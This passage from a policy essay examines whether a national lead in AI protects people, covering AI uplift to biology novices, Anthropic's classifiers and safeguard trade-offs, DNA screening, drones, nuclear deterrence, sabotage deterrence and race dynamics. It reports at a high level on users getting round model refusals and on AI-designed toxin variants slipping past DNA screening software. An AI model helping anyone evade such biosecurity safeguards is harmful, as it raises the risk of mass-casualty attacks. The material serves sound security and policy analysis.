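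AI helped far more with work on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for some of them. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 per cent range: 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, so the novices were not using the models' full abilities.

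*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) found that tacit skill, the usual explanation for the gap between the two studies, accounts for less of the gap than it seemed to. Tacit skill is the practical knowledge that people gain by doing laboratory work and can't easily get from text. Rodriguez and colleagues re-examined the laboratory notebooks and AI transcripts from Hong and colleagues' trial for one task that began with a decision on paper. The original analysis implied that 56 people in the AI group had made the right decision and that only 12 of them, or 21 per cent, had then succeeded at the bench. In fact, only 29 had used an approach that could have worked, so the success rate at the bench could have been as high as 41 per cent. Many of the others had followed bad advice from the models. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer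 make several of these mistakes. Some of the people who received bad advice would probably have failed anyway, but a trial with current models might well find a larger effect.

There are already signs that AI could help non-experts prepare a biological attack. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on research into more than 30 AI systems. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, the institute found that non-experts using AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus as those using only the internet. It also found that novices with AI could succeed at hard laboratory tasks.

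Trained people may gain more than beginners. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that someone with university-level biology can ask more precise questions and is better at spotting wrong answers. In April 2026 Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview with biologists who had doctorates but no expertise in weapons, according to *CB Threat Models*, part of an outside summary of the results. None produced a plan for a catastrophic attack that graders thought both owed a lot to the model and could credibly be carried out. In a separate trial of written laboratory plans, nobody wrote a complete plan, but participants made an average of 4.3 critical errors with Mythos Preview, compared with 6.6 with Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 with the older Opus 4.5 (*Section 2* of the same summary).

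Anthropic has since become less confident that its models are safe in this respect. In June the company judged that Mythos 5 could help people make known weapons but fell short of its threshold for new ones. It said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models, and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September it reached a similar conclusion about Mythos 5.1, again with some uncertainty. EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) reports that the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, warned about the threat in October, although the AI Security Institute had found that models still struggled to complete one kind of genetic design from start to finish.

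### Skill and motive

Sceptics can still point out that nobody has shown a novice making a dangerous pathogen with AI, and that a real attacker, unlike the people in Hong and colleagues' trial, would have to find a laboratory and materials without attracting attention. But an attacker could also take longer than the trial's eight weeks and ask other people for help. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that inexperience is a poor safeguard, because misuse may require only basic laboratory skills. They write for SecureBio, which works to prevent such misuse, and draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience.

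Amodei thinks the best objection is that most people who want to kill strangers may not want to do it with a disease. They might infect themselves, they couldn't easily choose their victims, and spreading a disease doesn't fit the military fantasies many of them have. The work could also take months, even with AI to guide them, and most disturbed people don't have that much patience.

Amodei still considers this "very flimsy protection". Motives change, and ideological terrorists have shown they will prepare for a long time, as the September 11 hijackers did. Even if the motive is extremely rare, it would only have to occur once. He would bet against an immediate attack once one becomes widely possible, but he sees a serious risk across millions of people over several years.

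History gives some support to both sides. The cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and skilled members, and killed 14 people with nerve gas in Tokyo in 1995. Amodei thinks contagious weapons were beyond even groups like this, so lack of skill probably protected people. But the cult had the motive, and Bruce Ivins, the biodefence researcher who seems to have sent the 2001 anthrax letters, had both motive and training. The case for precaution does not require many people like them, as the earlier calculation about large numbers of possible attackers showed.

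### Safeguards on the models

The first layer of defence is to stop AI models from helping with an attack. Users can sometimes get round a model's refusals, so Anthropic added classifiers in mid-2025. They account for close to 5 per cent of the cost of running some models. Amodei says the classifiers have generally held up well against sophisticated attempts to defeat them.

In Zhang and colleagues' study, 89.6 per cent of participants reported little difficulty in getting information with both peaceful and dangerous uses. This is weak evidence of a failure of safeguards, because only 11 per cent of the participants used Claude Opus 4, the first model that Anthropic released with its stricter protections. A developer that blocked all such information would also make its models useless to biologists, because much of it has ordinary scientific uses.

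Anthropic has had trouble blocking dangerous requests without also blocking harmless ones. In June it told users in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that Fable 5's safeguards, which also cover topics such as hacking, would intervene in under 5 per cent of sessions and would sometimes catch harmless requests. Two months later the company cut its biology blocks by about 85 per cent, as Constantin reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). It continued to block work in fields such as virology and toxicology, which people also need for developing vaccines and antidotes.

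A classifier can examine a request, but someone designing a vaccine can make the same request as someone designing a weapon. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases of scientists using Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons. The company does not claim that any of them intended harm. In one case, the classifiers restricted a researcher to Anthropic's weakest models, which probably limited the help considerably. In two others, the classifiers did little to hinder the work because they were designed to keep novices away from known weapons, and the researchers were studying new compounds that might become medicines.

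Scientists can work on biological weapons without knowing it. Biopreparat, the Soviet Union's secret weapons programme, employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive research. A classifier could not have detected harmful intent in those researchers, because they had none. Anthropic concludes that it can safely offer the most advanced biological abilities only to vetted users. Biomedical organisations have been able to apply for the version with fewer restrictions through an expanded programme since November, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Vetting can check who people are and where they work, but it would probably have approved many of Biopreparat's scientists.

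These safeguards are mostly voluntary. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, notes that no legal limits back up the company's own rules. Amodei wants the law to require that outside experts test how useful the most powerful models are for making biological weapons, and to let the government block unsafe releases.

### Screening orders for DNA

Someone who has learned how to make a pathogen still needs the material. Companies that synthesise DNA can compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. This works whether the customer learned from AI, a textbook or a university course.

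Many DNA synthesis companies screen orders badly or not at all. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 providers fulfilled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus. When he wrote in January 2026, no US federal law required them to screen. Teran (2026), in *AIxBio Horizon Scan*, reported the first serious bipartisan bill to do so that spring. In September, Gounder still counted DNA screening among the gaps in American rules. When screening is voluntary, the last few companies to adopt it matter as much as the first, because even if 36 of the 38 had refused the order, a buyer could still have gone to the other two.

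AI has made screening harder because it can design a protein that may work like a known toxin but has a different sequence. In October 2025 a Microsoft-led team including Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz reported in *Science* that existing screening software missed many such designs. Before publishing, the team warned the software's developers and helped them repair it. The repaired software caught about 97 per cent of the designs that seemed most likely to work. The team judged this by computer and did not make the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have been harmful.

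The screening software is easier to repair than most biological defenses, because a few developers could fix it for many companies at once, without anyone having to be vaccinated. But some designs still got through, and better design tools may create more that do, so the developers will need to keep testing and repairing the software. A country's lead in AI could help them do this before attackers have the same tools, though the repairs only help at companies that use the software.

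Limits on information and materials are also less effective against governments, which have their own scientists and laboratories. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) describes an analysis that recommends nine layers of defence for this reason. The analysis concludes that cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker, but a state programme mostly has to be deterred.

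### Finding an outbreak early

If prevention fails, health agencies need to detect an outbreak quickly. They can test sewage for known viruses, which catches infections among people who haven't seen a doctor. Metagenomic sequencing reads fragments of all the genetic material in a sample, so it can also reveal a pathogen that nobody thought to look for. AI can sort through billions of these fragments and flag those that are unfamiliar, becoming more common or apparently engineered. In Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026), the epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina says AI is fundamentally changing how public health workers build such detection systems.

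A new pathogen is hard to detect in sewage because it makes up a tiny share of the genetic material there. If that share rises in proportion to infections, sequencing ten times as many fragments makes the outbreak detectable when a tenth as many people are infected. If infections double every three days, that is only about ten days sooner. Officials would lose that gain if they spent ten days debating whether the alarm was real.

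Officials will have good reason to doubt an alarm for a biological attack. If a country tests 100 sites every day, and each test has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm, it will get about 36 false alarms a year and perhaps no real attack in a decade. AI may be able to reduce the number of false alarms, and a second test can rule out many of those that remain, but someone still has to decide whether to close an airport on incomplete evidence. Officials could save time by agreeing beforehand what they will do at each level of evidence.

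### Vaccines and antibodies

AI can help choose which part of a pathogen a vaccine should teach the body to recognise, but vaccine design was already fast. In January 2020 Moderna settled on the design of its Covid-19 vaccine about two days after scientists published the virus's genome. Britain authorised the first fully tested Covid-19 vaccine, made by Pfizer and BioNTech, almost 11 months after the genome was published. Most of that time went on testing, manufacturing and approval, and people then had to get their injections.

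Speeding up the design alone would therefore save very little time. Amodei hopes that AI will also shorten testing, for example by predicting which doses are toxic or reducing the number of patients a trial needs. He wants regulators to decide now what evidence they would accept from such methods. Drugs typically take seven or eight years to get through the American and European regulatory systems, though regulators move much faster in an emergency.

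A vaccine in 100 days would be a great improvement, but it might still come too late if nothing else slowed the disease. If infections doubled every three days, one case would become 8.6 billion in 99 days, more than the number of people on Earth. A real outbreak could not reach that number because it would run out of people to infect, but other measures would still be needed to slow its spread until a vaccine was ready.

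Antibodies can protect someone immediately, while a vaccine takes time to produce an immune response. AI can propose and compare many candidate antibodies, and doctors could give the best ones to nurses and other people at high risk. But antibodies are usually expensive to make in large amounts, their protection wears off, and the pathogen may change so that they no longer work. These limits matter less when a country needs to protect 100,000 health workers than when it needs to protect 100 million people.

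### Masks, clean air and ultraviolet light

Physical protection works before anyone has identified the pathogen. A well-fitting respirator filters out both viruses and bacteria, and ventilation and air filters remove them from a room. Far-ultraviolet light can inactivate airborne microbes and barely penetrates human skin, but researchers are still studying how well and how safely it works in ordinary rooms. These measures do little against diseases that spread through food or insects.

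Combining partial measures can stop an outbreak that one measure alone would not. If each infected person would normally infect three others, masks that halve transmission reduce that to 1.5, and the outbreak keeps growing. If cleaner air halves it again, to 0.75, the outbreak shrinks. These figures apply only if both measures cover everywhere the disease spreads, and most people take their masks off at home.

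AI might help design better filters or identify the buildings that need them most. The main obstacles, though, are money and preparation, and even a country with the world's best AI would be badly prepared without stockpiles of protective equipment. A government has to buy masks before an attack and replace them when they get old, and a school has to install its air filters before anyone is ill.

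### Why a national lead helps less

A lead in AI gives defenders time, but the slowest biological defences take longer than the lead is likely to last. Open-weight models are no more than about a year behind the frontier, so a drug that takes seven years to approve will arrive long after attackers have the AI that prompted its development. A fix to screening software could easily be ready in time, and masks could be too if someone orders them at once.

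Safeguards on a company's servers also do nothing about open-weight models. A developer may justify a new release by showing that it adds little to what people can already download. Before releasing Beam, the AI company Reflection compared it with the open-weight model Kimi K3. Novices used one model or the other to write plans for making a dangerous virus, and graders looked for 14 things a successful plan should contain. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) notes that the results were not statistically significant and that nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. The comparison is a reasonable way to judge what one release adds, but if each new model is slightly more helpful than the last, ten releases could add a great deal of risk without any of them failing the test.

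A country that keeps its best AI at home still can't keep out a disease that travellers carry before they feel ill. Its people are safer if clinics abroad, even in a rival country, can identify the disease quickly and get vaccines.

Rival states have a reason to cooperate against biological attacks that they lack in an arms race, because none of them can count on keeping a contagious disease away from its own people. Amodei, who is generally sceptical about international cooperation on AI, sees some chance of it here, since "even dictatorships do not want massive bioterrorist attacks." The Soviet Union joined the treaty banning biological weapons and secretly built its Biopreparat weapons programme anyway, so a promise without inspections may not be reliable. Sharing outbreak warnings or requiring DNA companies to screen orders takes less trust, because each country benefits from its own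 measures even if another breaks its word.

### Protection without frontier AI

Many of the best biological defences don't need an AI model as good as the attacker's. Examples include identity checks on DNA orders, stockpiles of respirators, and paying people to stay at home when they are ill. Several of these measures would also save lives in a natural outbreak, so they would be worth some of their cost even without an attack.

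This is a serious problem for the Need premise in biology. Frontier AI could still help find new treatments, recognise engineered pathogens and keep screening software up to date. But a country that spent everything on its lead in AI and nothing on masks or laboratories would have bought the wrong protection. The Threat premise looks stronger than it did in 2025, because models have become better at the steps where they used to mislead beginners. That is a reason to start on the ordinary defences soon, since some take years to put in place.

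## Protection against a hostile state

Whether a lead in AI protects people from a hostile state depends on what the lead adds to their own country's forces and on how the hostile state reacts. Unlike a gang that attacks a hospital's computers, a hostile state already has an air force and may well respond to a rival's new defences by building more weapons.

Amodei thinks democracies need to lead in AI. He writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that they must "match and outclass" autocracies militarily, and gives high priority to using AI to defend Ukraine and Taiwan. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he warns that a Chinese lead would let projects tied to the Communist Party dominate democracies by force, for example with AI-driven drones.

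Bauschard (2026), who writes about AI and education, calls this argument "more asserted than demonstrated" in *The Race to What*. He agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he finds no account of how a somewhat better model turns into military domination, since somebody still has to mine the minerals, build the aircraft, train the crews and move everything to the war. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion, even though it assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists. A state would still have to apply its AGI to particular tasks, more cheaply than it could do them by other means, and CNAS thinks this could sometimes be unworkable.

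### From a better model to a better defence

Amodei uses drones as his example, and the war in Ukraine shows how AI can make them more effective. Russia jams the radio links between Ukrainian pilots and their drones, so some drones carry software that steers them for the last part of the flight. In March 2025 Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimated that such software raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. At those rates, one drone with the software hits about as many targets as five without it.

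That is a large gain, but an enemy with five times as many ordinary drones would cancel it. Only about 10,000 of the nearly 2 million drones Ukraine bought in 2024 were equipped with AI. The software also has to run on a cheap chip inside the drone, so it is far smaller than a frontier model. Both armies can also avoid jamming without AI, by trailing a fibre-optic cable behind the drone.

Factories matter at least as much in air defence. According to the Ukrainian air force, Russia launched more than 6,000 long-range drones in July 2025. If Ukraine had stopped 90 per cent of them, over 600 would still have got through. By rough public estimates, each drone costs Russia about $35,000 and a Patriot interceptor missile costs about $4 million, so a defender relying on Patriots would spend over 100 times as much per drone as the attacker. Ukraine has turned to interceptor drones that cost a few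 thousand dollars each. AI can help them follow a target, but the cost ratio changed mainly because Ukraine had a cheap design it could make in large numbers. Making them requires electricity from a grid that Russia keeps bombing.

China makes most of the world's small commercial drones, so the United States could have the better AI model while China had the larger drone fleet. Bauschard has this kind of case in mind.

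Anthropic expects new models to reach the battlefield quickly. It reports that the Chinese military is already buying commercial AI, including DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles, and thinks a government could field a new capability in "weeks, not years." That is plausible for software on existing drones. But a national lead in AI doesn't help contractors if their own military bars them from using the leading model. *US AI arms race* (2026) describes how the US Air Force told major contractors in mid-July to remove Anthropic's products from weapons software by 1 September. The Pentagon changed course about a month after the order.

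AI may help sooner with military intelligence, because much of the equipment is already in place. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, who co-wrote a *Foreign Affairs* essay on AI and nuclear deterrence, told 80,000 Hours that the United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can digest. AI could go through them all and detect an army preparing to move.

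A warning only helps if leaders act on it. Before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the United States warned of the attack for months, but several European governments doubted it. AI could also give false warnings. Erin Dumbacher argues in Foreign Affairs that humans must keep control of nuclear early-warning systems until engineers can stop AI from reporting patterns that don't exist or treating fake ones as real.

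AI might also bring new weapons sooner. OpenAI imagines AI making research on undersea sensors ten times faster from 2030. By 2040, before the last of twelve planned American missile submarines had first deployed, the field would have made as much progress as it would have made in a century at the old pace. A navy would still have to build the sensors and put them in the sea. If a weapon takes two years to design and eight to test, manufacture and train crews for, AI that finishes the design in a day still leaves eight years. Simulation and robots could shorten those eight years too, but probably not to a few months.

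This weakens Aschenbrenner's comparison with the Gulf War. The coalition's lead of 20 to 30 years was in weapons it already owned and had trained people to use. It also spent months shipping the weapons to Saudi Arabia, which had agreed to host them. The war is good evidence that a long lead in working equipment can be decisive, but poor evidence that a lead of a few months in AI models would be.

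Amodei also expects AI to advise governments on strategy, as a "virtual Bismarck". Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* distinguishes better decisions from faster ones, and argues that political and military realities limit the advantage of both, because enemies hide information and lie, and leaders may ignore good advice. Winter-Levy points out that the United States had clearly superior technology in Vietnam and against the Taliban, and lost both wars.

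### Coercion and covert influence

A state can also threaten people without invading. In 2025 China pressured the United States by restricting exports of rare-earth metals, which factories need for motors and magnets. American companies had better AI models at the time, but they still needed the metals. AI may help find substitutes, but someone would still have to open the mines and refineries to produce them.

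Nuclear weapons limit what even a much richer state can demand. Winter-Levy notes that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, and the United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic output. Neither advantage has given the United States much power over the issues those governments care about most. He thinks such contests depend more on which side is willing to run the greater risk of nuclear war. A country that grew richer through a lead in AI would face the same limit, although its lead might give it more power over a country that has no nuclear weapons and no ally willing to use them on its behalf.

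One form of covert influence that worries Amodei is an AI agent that gets to know someone over years and gradually shapes all their opinions. A defender with better AI might find networks of fake accounts sooner, but an attacker only needs a model that writes convincingly, and open-weight models already do. Who owns the apps people use and what data those apps collect probably matter more than who has the better AI. CNAS recommends limiting the reach of authoritarian digital infrastructure and offering other countries an alternative. Both depend on money and diplomacy as well as good models.

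### Would nuclear weapons still deter an attack?

Nuclear deterrence depends on a country's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, known as a "second strike" capability. An attacker could try to remove that ability by destroying all the country's weapons at once, cutting the links that carry the order to fire, or shooting down the missiles that survive.

Other writers share part of Amodei's worry about the safety of submarines and warning satellites. Shanahan writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that AI that reliably finds submerged missile submarines could weaken a state's confidence that it could retaliate. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* explains that a disarming strike is nearly impossible today because the attacker doesn't know where all the launchers and submarines are, and its missiles are not fast and precise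 enough to destroy the silos in time.

Lalwani and Winter-Levy expect finding submarines to stay very difficult. Radar hardly works underwater, and although low-frequency sound travels a long way, the sea distorts it and is full of other noise. Submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide. AI could combine sonar with magnetic readings and satellite images of faint wakes on the surface, but an attacker would have to find every submarine at the same time, because a single one can carry as many as 200 warheads.

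A simple calculation shows how hard this is. Suppose a country has 10 submarines and 100 truck-mounted nuclear missiles, and the attacker is equally likely to find each of them.

| Chance of finding each | Chance of finding all 110 | Average number missed |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.4% | 5.5 |
| 99% | 33% | 1.1 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 0.1 |

Even with a 99.9 per cent chance of finding each target, the attacker has a one in ten chance of missing at least one. This calculation treats each search as independent, so it understates the chances of an attacker who has stolen the full list of locations and overstates those of one whose AI is fooled by a trick that works on every truck. The attacker also has to destroy what it finds, and can't rehearse the attack on the real targets.

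The defender can make the search harder with cheap measures, such as netting over roads, decoy trucks or recordings of submarines played under water. Decoys also make missile defence harder, and they cost less than interceptors. Winter-Levy says American officials have discussed spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. Even a perfect missile shield could miss a bomb delivered another way. In June 2025 Ukraine hid more than 100 small drones in lorries, drove them deep into Russia and used them to hit bombers on their airfields.

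Winter-Levy considers cyberattacks on command systems the most plausible way for AI to matter, and the hardest to assess. States protect these systems heavily, with backups that use different software and radio frequencies. Some states have also prepared for losing them. British submarines, for example, carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which may tell the commander to retaliate if Britain has been destroyed.

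How reassuring this is depends partly on how much damage a country would accept. Many academics think a strike that destroys 90 per cent of an enemy's weapons is pointless, since the remaining 10 per cent would still be devastating. American policy has long treated losing two cities as very different from losing twenty. A leader who takes the second view might be tempted by AI that is good but not perfect.

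If AI progress outpaces a rival's ability to adapt, the rival's weapons could also be exposed for a time. Something similar happened from the 1960s to the 1980s, when the US Navy was quite good at tracking Soviet submarines. A sudden improvement in AI that analyzes existing intelligence would be especially dangerous because the rival might not know it had happened, whereas it would almost certainly notice large numbers of new sensors in the ocean. Lalwani and Winter-Levy say a very fast AI takeoff could change their conclusion.

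Their case is still stronger for the next few years, and it counts against the Need premise. Several of the countermeasures that protect nuclear forces, such as netting, decoys and faster trucks, don't require powerful AI, contrary to Amodei's argument that countermeasures work only with comparably powerful AI. A nuclear-armed country that falls behind in AI can probably still deter an invasion, and for the same reason a rival that gets ahead probably can't dictate terms to it.

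### How a rival may react

The security dilemma is particularly hard to avoid with AI because the same system can serve both defence and attack. An AI that analyses satellite images can warn Taiwan of an invasion fleet, but it can also look for Chinese missile trucks, and Beijing cannot easily tell which it is doing.

A frightened nuclear power could build more warheads, keep its launchers moving or let junior officers fire without orders from the capital. Each step would make its weapons harder to eliminate but also raise the risk of an accident. Horowitz (2026) adds that nuclear states seem less likely to use AI in ways that speed up escalation when they are confident they could retaliate after a nuclear attack. So an American lead in AI that threatens China's submarines might make China hand more of its nuclear decisions to machines, which would make Americans less safe too.

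*AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* criticizes Amodei for never mentioning the security dilemma. It also objects that "autocratic" describes how a government treats its own people, while the danger to other countries depends on whether it is aggressive. This second objection is fair, since autocracies can leave their neighbours alone and democracies have started wars, as the United States did in Iraq in 2003. There is still reason to see China as a threat, because it claims Taiwan and has not ruled out taking it by force, and Anthropic accuses it of hacking governments and companies around the world. Those are better grounds for the Threat premise than China's form of government, and they also suggest more specific protection. For example, mines, anti-ship missiles and stores of fuel may help Taiwan more than a general American lead in AI.

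The objection also exposes a weakness in the coalition strategy. Aschenbrenner would have the coalition promise to stay out of China's internal affairs. Amodei writes that democracies should use their intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside", and that a dominant coalition could limit autocracies' abuses. He also considers the view that autocracy is unacceptable once powerful AI exists. There are good moral reasons to want an end to AI-powered repression, but a Chinese leader who reads these passages has little reason to believe that a coalition with overwhelming power would keep its promise, and so has more reason to fight before it gets that power.

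### Deterrence by threatening sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published in March 2025, assumes that rivals won't wait while one state pursues dominance. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) describes it as a counterpart of nuclear mutual assured destruction, in which rivals sabotage any state's aggressive bid to dominate through AI.

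The sabotage could begin with a covert cyberattack that ruins a training run and end with missiles aimed at a data centre. Hendrycks and his co-authors think AI projects are so easy to sabotage that the major powers already deter one another this way. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* proposes that states keep this deterrence stable by telling one another in advance how they would escalate, putting data centres far from cities, and letting rivals see something of what happens inside them. The strategy also includes keeping dangerous AI from terrorists and strengthening each country's own economy and armed forces.

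MAIM is meant to protect people by keeping either side from getting far enough ahead to dominate the other, rather than by giving one side a lead. Wang had promoted a very different idea two months earlier, when he took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Donald Trump that "America Must Win the AI War," as Transformer reports.

MAIM works only if China would rather risk a conflict than let the United States get superintelligence alone. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* therefore begins by examining whether China expects an American monopoly on superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. It also points out that treating the United States as a single decision-maker is a simplification, because private companies make many of the key American decisions. For example, a company might ignore a warning that China sent to Washington.

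The comparison with nuclear weapons is weak in other ways. Everybody would notice a nuclear attack, but CNAS thinks AGI may arrive gradually and without visible signs. A rival might then strike an ordinary project by mistake or miss a dangerous one. A company can also rebuild a data centre or copy its model to another one, so destroying a data centre is a much smaller punishment than destroying a city. And if a state starts to move its computers underground, its rivals have a reason to attack before it finishes.

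*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* rejects the threats of preventive war and proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead. This approach would do less to stop a government determined to dominate, but it would also make a mistake less likely to start a war. MAIM is more persuasive as a warning about what rivals might do than as a system to rely on for safety.

### The risk of preventive attack

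A state that fears a rival's future power may attack before the rival gains it. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash ask whether AGI could tempt states to do this. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, in his newsletter Import AI, sums up their answer as yes, "if people believe in powerful AI".

An example shows why belief matters so much. A government thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its rival's AI will soon leave it helpless, and that a strike on the rival's data centres has an even chance of preventing this. It counts helplessness as a loss of 100 and the war that would follow a strike as a loss of 20. On average, a strike would prevent a loss of 5 but cause a loss of 20, so the government waits. If it comes to believe the chance of helplessness is 60 per cent, a strike would prevent an average loss of 30 and starts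 to look worthwhile, although the rival's AI may not have changed. But if the war might turn nuclear and the government counts that risk as a loss of 100, a strike would not be justified even if the government were certain of the danger.

Perry World House argues that leaders who understand the limits of superior intelligence should see little reason for such a war. A RAND summary reprinted as *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* says uncertainty about AGI could make the pressure to attack especially strong, but could also discourage leaders from taking great risks over a danger they can't measure.

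Jacob Stokes, who wrote CNAS's report, wants American officials to rehearse when and how they would act against a Chinese AGI project. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) reported on the proposal in September. In reply, a commentary on the Chinese-language news site Huaqiao argued that competition in technology is no reason to declare war. It quoted the American arms analyst William Hartung, who called strikes on such a project extremely reckless.

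China could reason the same way. Bauschard cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, which warned that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects if it thought American companies were close to AGI. An overwhelming American lead could look to Beijing like a "closing window". The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* also argues that treating AI as a contest with one winner makes war more likely, including over Taiwan.

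Anthropic, by contrast, argues for a large lead. It says that a close race would push companies to skip safety work and make governments reluctant to regulate, and that China will be more willing to discuss safety if the United States is far ahead. Both arguments could be right at different times, because a close race tempts both sides to neglect safety, while a fast-growing lead gives the side that is behind a reason to act soon. A lead may be most dangerous when it frightens the rival but cannot yet protect anyone.

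### Can one bloc win by racing?

Tegmark objects in *The AGI Entente Delusion* (2024) that nobody would win the race to AGI. He expects companies to be able to build AGI before they know how to control it, so he calls the contest a suicide race, in which both blocs lose if either builds it. He proposes that each government forbid its own companies to build AGI until they can show they can control it, and use more limited AI for medicine, industry and defence in the meantime. He thinks China would do this out of self-interest, since its rulers don't want to lose power to a machine either.

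The usual reply is that restraint by one side leaves that side exposed. *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) objects even to the much milder slowdown that Amodei now proposes. RAND has modelled the decision to accelerate as a trade-off between the expected gain from being first and the perceived risks.

A small example shows where the two sides disagree. Suppose a bloc gains 10 if it wins and loses 10 if its rival wins, while everyone loses 100 if an AI escapes control. Let *c* be the chance of losing control if anyone races, and suppose two racing blocs are equally likely to win. One bloc can then expect the following.

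| | Rival races | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **We race** | −100*c* | 10 − 110*c* |
| **We hold back** | −10 − 90*c* | 0 |

As Leavy says, if the rival races, holding back is always worse than racing. But as Tegmark says, both blocs do better if neither races than if both do. If the rival holds back, racing is the better choice only when *c* is below about 9 per cent. A government that puts the danger lower than that will be tempted to cheat on any agreement, while one that puts it higher would keep to an agreement if it could check that the other side was too.

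The example assumes that one side's restraint doesn't make the other's AI any safer. This may be too pessimistic, because a rival under less pressure might take more care. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) likewise finds that shared catastrophic risks could create conditions for cooperation.

Amodei has moved some way towards Tegmark's position. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he calls for slowing progress in three steps: placing outside evaluators inside each company, coordinating among democracies, and then coordinating with authoritarian governments. He would let democracies slow down by no more than their lead over China. But he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, and late-2026 estimates put the lead at nine months at most. To get that much time, democracies would have to lengthen their lead, or China would have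 to slow down too.

*Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap* (Vagle, 2026) argues that people who expect a slowdown to let China win overestimate Beijing's capabilities. The title refers to the late 1950s, when American politicians demanded more missiles to close a nonexistent gap with the Soviet Union. China's shortage of chips supports Vagle's argument, at least while export controls last. The American and Chinese leaders also discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks.

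### Who is protected

Citizens of the leading state have the best chance of benefiting, because their government decides where the drones and air defences go. But they also live near the data centres a rival would want to destroy.

Countries that rely on an ally for protection also depend on that ally's political decisions. In March 2025, during a political dispute, the United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine for about a week, although the war was continuing and the American lead in satellites and AI had not shrunk. An ally is better protected if it can run the models on its own computers and make its own ammunition. But hosting a partner's equipment also carries risks. In March 2026, during its conflict with the United States, Iran bombed Amazon's data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates.

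Countries without frontier AI would benefit if the lead prevented a great-power war, which would hurt them too. Otherwise, they may have to choose whose AI to depend on. *AI National Security Scenarios*, a report from an expert workshop, lists economic and military decline among the risks for countries that adopt AI too slowly. Amodei's coalition would admit countries that reject AI-powered repression, but it would exclude people whose governments refuse to do so, through no fault of their own.

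The rival state's citizens get the least protection. Amodei says the Chinese people are the most likely to suffer from AI-powered repression by their own government. An American lead in AI does not protect them from that, and a government that feels surrounded may even watch its people more closely. Chinese citizens would also be among the first to die in a strike on Chinese data centres, and they have no vote in either country's decision.

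### Telling a protective lead from a provocative one

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) suggests that the United States should concentrate on avoiding disaster on the way to AGI, whoever gets there first. It proposes making the AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter an adversary's new weapons. Using a lead in AI this way would look different from using it to seek dominance.

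| What to observe | Protective | Provocative |
|---|---|---|
| Where new AI goes first | Air defence, power grids, warning of invasion | Finding the rival's submarines and mobile missiles |
| The rival's nuclear forces | Number and readiness stay steady | More warheads, and more officers able to fire them |
| Allies | Can keep defending themselves if the leader withdraws help | Lose their defences when the leader changes its mind |
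| What leaders say | They describe limits and how others can check them | They promise decisive or permanent superiority |
| Results | Fewer attacks and less damage from each | More military incidents and near misses |

No single row is conclusive. China has been enlarging its nuclear arsenal for years, and at most part of that growth is a reaction to American AI. A sharp change soon after a new American capability appeared would be stronger evidence of a reaction than the long-run trend. Outsiders also can't see whether a navy is using its best AI to look for submarines. A government that wants its rivals to believe it isn't doing this will have to offer them something they can check, such as inspections of its largest data centres or limits on where it puts undersea sensors.

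## Does the protecting AI obey its owners?

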